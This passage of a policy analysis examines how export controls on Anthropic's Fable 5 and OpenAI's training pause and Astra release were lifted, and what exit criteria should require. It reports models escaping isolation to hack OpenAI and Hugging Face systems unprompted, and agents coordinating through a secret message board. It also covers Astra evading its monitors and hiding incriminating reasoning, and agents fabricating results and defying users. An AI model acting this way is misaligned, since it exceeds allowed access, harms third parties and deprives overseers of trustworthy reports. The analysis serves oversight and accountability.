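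Two facts support the leverage reading. First, on the day the controls ended, Anthropic listed commitments to give officials earlier access to models and safeguards, notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research and help build a common industry standard. Some of this continued existing work, and all of it may be useful, but none of it makes Fable 5 harder for a foreign spy to misuse in July. Lutnick nevertheless cited Anthropic's cooperation in his letter of 26 June as one of the reasons for loosening the controls.

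The second is a remark by Kessler. A representative doubted that the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that developers who stay outside it have now learned that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. The remark shows that he saw the episode as a useful warning. It does not show that the warning was the purpose, because an official can hold that view and still have acted in June out of honest alarm.

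We can't tell these motives apart from the public evidence, and a published criterion would have made that much easier. If the order had listed a safety test, and the controls had stayed in place after Anthropic passed it until the company made further promises, the government's use of the controls as leverage would have been visible. Although the government did not show that lifting the controls was right, it probably was, mainly because the evidence for imposing them looks thin.

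Anthropic has proposed a way to judge the next case. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. The scale could help officials decide when to act, but the announced version sets no score at which a restriction should begin or end. Drafters should also watch the first criterion, because the same jailbreak will score lower as weaker public models improve, even though it does as much damage as before.

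### OpenAI's three restrictions

OpenAI's "pause" consisted of several restrictions, so auditors have to judge the exit from each one separately. One halted some training for two weeks, another held back the largest training run, and a third delayed Astra's release.

The first restriction followed a security incident in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

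OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response. The company immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once it met new controls. It also halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. During this two-week halt, it strengthened the isolation of its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

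The second restriction was the hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run. The condition for ending it, given in the post of 18 August, was that OpenAI would first do smaller-scale training and tests to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

The third concerned Astra, which OpenAI says took no part in the July incident. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing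 cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards in place.

Only the third restriction was preceded by much written policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards against a Critical model's risks during development as well as before release. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All of them belong to OpenAI, and the standard they apply, "sufficiently minimize", includes no number.

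### What OpenAI said when it resumed

The reason for ending the two-week halt matches the reason for starting it. Models had escaped from a badly isolated environment, so OpenAI isolated its environments better. This exit resembles a product repair and is the best supported of the three, although outsiders mostly have to take OpenAI's word that the isolation now works.

The restart of the largest run is harder to defend. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, ten days after announcing the condition. It explained on 1 September that it had held such runs back while setting "higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment, and had restarted this one once the new requirements were in place. This explanation is mostly about the environment, whereas the August condition had also called for evidence about the model.

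OpenAI may well have had that evidence, since the same post reports encouraging alignment results for Astra. But the post doesn't connect those results to the restart. The run was also meant to produce future versions of Astra, and results from the current version are useful but indirect evidence about those, because more reinforcement learning can change how a model behaves. A reader comparing the two posts would have to guess which results, if any, met the August condition.

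On 1 September, as the restriction on Astra ended, OpenAI concluded that the model had Critical ability, which it had previously been unable to rule out. In the same post, it judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The framework makes release depend on safeguards, so the whole case for release rested on the evidence about them.

| Result OpenAI cited | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Pass mark published beforehand |
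|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused in tests of cyber jailbreaks | 91.5% | 59% | None |
| Tests in which the model went after off-limits targets | 0% | 56% | None |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | About half of Sol's | Not given | None |

OpenAI may have had pass marks internally. It refers to stricter alignment thresholds and to new alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, and a test can only block a model if somebody has decided what counts as failure. Publishing the pass marks before the results would have taken OpenAI little effort, and readers could then have checked the decision against them.

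### Better than the last model

Without a threshold, OpenAI's case depends on comparing Astra with Sol. Astra complied with 8.5% of the jailbreak requests and Sol with 41%, so Astra's failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's. But Astra is also much better at hacking. If a successful attacker could do more than about five times as much damage with Astra as with Sol, the better refusals would not offset the added damage.

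The refusal rate measures only one layer of protection. OpenAI also runs classifiers on users' requests and watches for suspicious accounts, and at launch it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The complete product should therefore fail less than 8.5% of the time. A regulator would want to know that overall failure rate, which can't be determined from a result for the model alone.

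The second row of the table comes from a test that OpenAI built after the July incident. Models attempted the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the agents had escaped, in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby. The test measured whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. The safeguards only monitored the models and did not intervene. Astra did not try to attack those systems, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

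This result is the most relevant of the three because the test recreates the failure that started the first pause. How much it proves depends on the number of tests and on whether Astra's training had included anything similar. After 30 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, and after 300, just under 1%. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how the test relates to Astra's training and to the incident. Readers needed that information when OpenAI made its decision.

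However, OpenAI also disclosed on the day of release that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra sometimes evades its monitors when told to, has more control over its written reasoning, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and stresses that the evasion occurred mostly when testers asked for it.

This is a risk in itself, and it also weakens the rest of the evidence. The post of 1 September presented monitoring of Astra's reasoning as an added layer of protection, two days before OpenAI disclosed that this layer worked less well on Astra. If the flags in the coding tasks came partly from reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop in flags may have occurred because Astra now leaves things out of its written reasoning. In Google's training run, mentions of shortcuts fell as the use of shortcuts rose,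 which shows that this can happen.

An exit criterion for the held run could have forced OpenAI to weigh the decline before restarting. An invented version, written on 18 August, might read:

> The run may start once a red team with a week's access has failed to reach the internet from the training environment, the newest version of Astra has gone after no off-limits target in 300 tests unlike any in its training, and the monitors have caught at least 90 of 100 acts of sabotage that testers told the model to hide. An outside assessor confirms the three results and publishes them before the run starts.

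Astra might have passed the first two parts comfortably, but the third is doubtful because "sometimes" could mean one evasion in 50 or one in three. The figure of 90 is debatable, but OpenAI would have had to defend any lower figure before it knew the score.

### Who checked, and what OpenAI has published since

The most detailed outside work is a 91-page analysis of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published it on 26 August. The analysis describes how the agents coordinated through a secret message board. But OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis can't support the decision to restart training six weeks later.

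METR has asked for wider access in future cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from test environments or fabricated results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Anyone auditing a restart would need much the same access.

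OpenAI moved in that direction on 16 November, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It began eleven weeks after the restart, so it will mainly be useful for later decisions.

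The written standard is also changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. To its credit, OpenAI judged Astra under the existing framework rather than wait for a new one that might have been easier to satisfy. The new framework apparently had not been published by early December.

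OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further than the old framework. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had restarted such a run a month earlier. The restart cannot fairly be called a breach of a standard that OpenAI had not yet published, but the paper indicates what the company now thinks a restart should require.

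OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, came later still and describes protections from training through internal use to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, under these protections, training takes place offline and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It also reports the most checkable number: OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

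An assessor could verify the 35-second figure by timing an unannounced drill. But it covers only how fast OpenAI can stop a model after deciding to, and detection may take much longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, and staff then had another 30 minutes to resolve it. The automatic stop removes that delay when a model reaches the internet, provided the monitors detect it.

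The pause delayed research, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. A company willing to accept both was probably taking the danger seriously. OpenAI's results also suggest that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor. But the evidence is too limited to establish that the safeguards were sufficient for a model this capable, and OpenAI never publicly showed that it had met its own condition for the largest run.

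The table applies the seven parts to what each decision-maker is known to have written before the exit.

| Part | Export controls | OpenAI's pause and release |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be shown | That the risk of diversion is acceptable | That safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk; for the largest run, "more evidence of alignment" |
| Measure | None | None |
| Threshold | None | None published |
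| Test method and amount of evidence | None | Smaller-scale training and tests, with no amount stated |
| Who tests and who decides | The Commerce Department, for both | OpenAI, for both, with some outside testing |
| Deadline and default | No deadline; the controls continue | No deadline; the pause continues |
| Reimposing or changing | No rule; Commerce can send another letter | No rule for reimposing; OpenAI can revise its framework |
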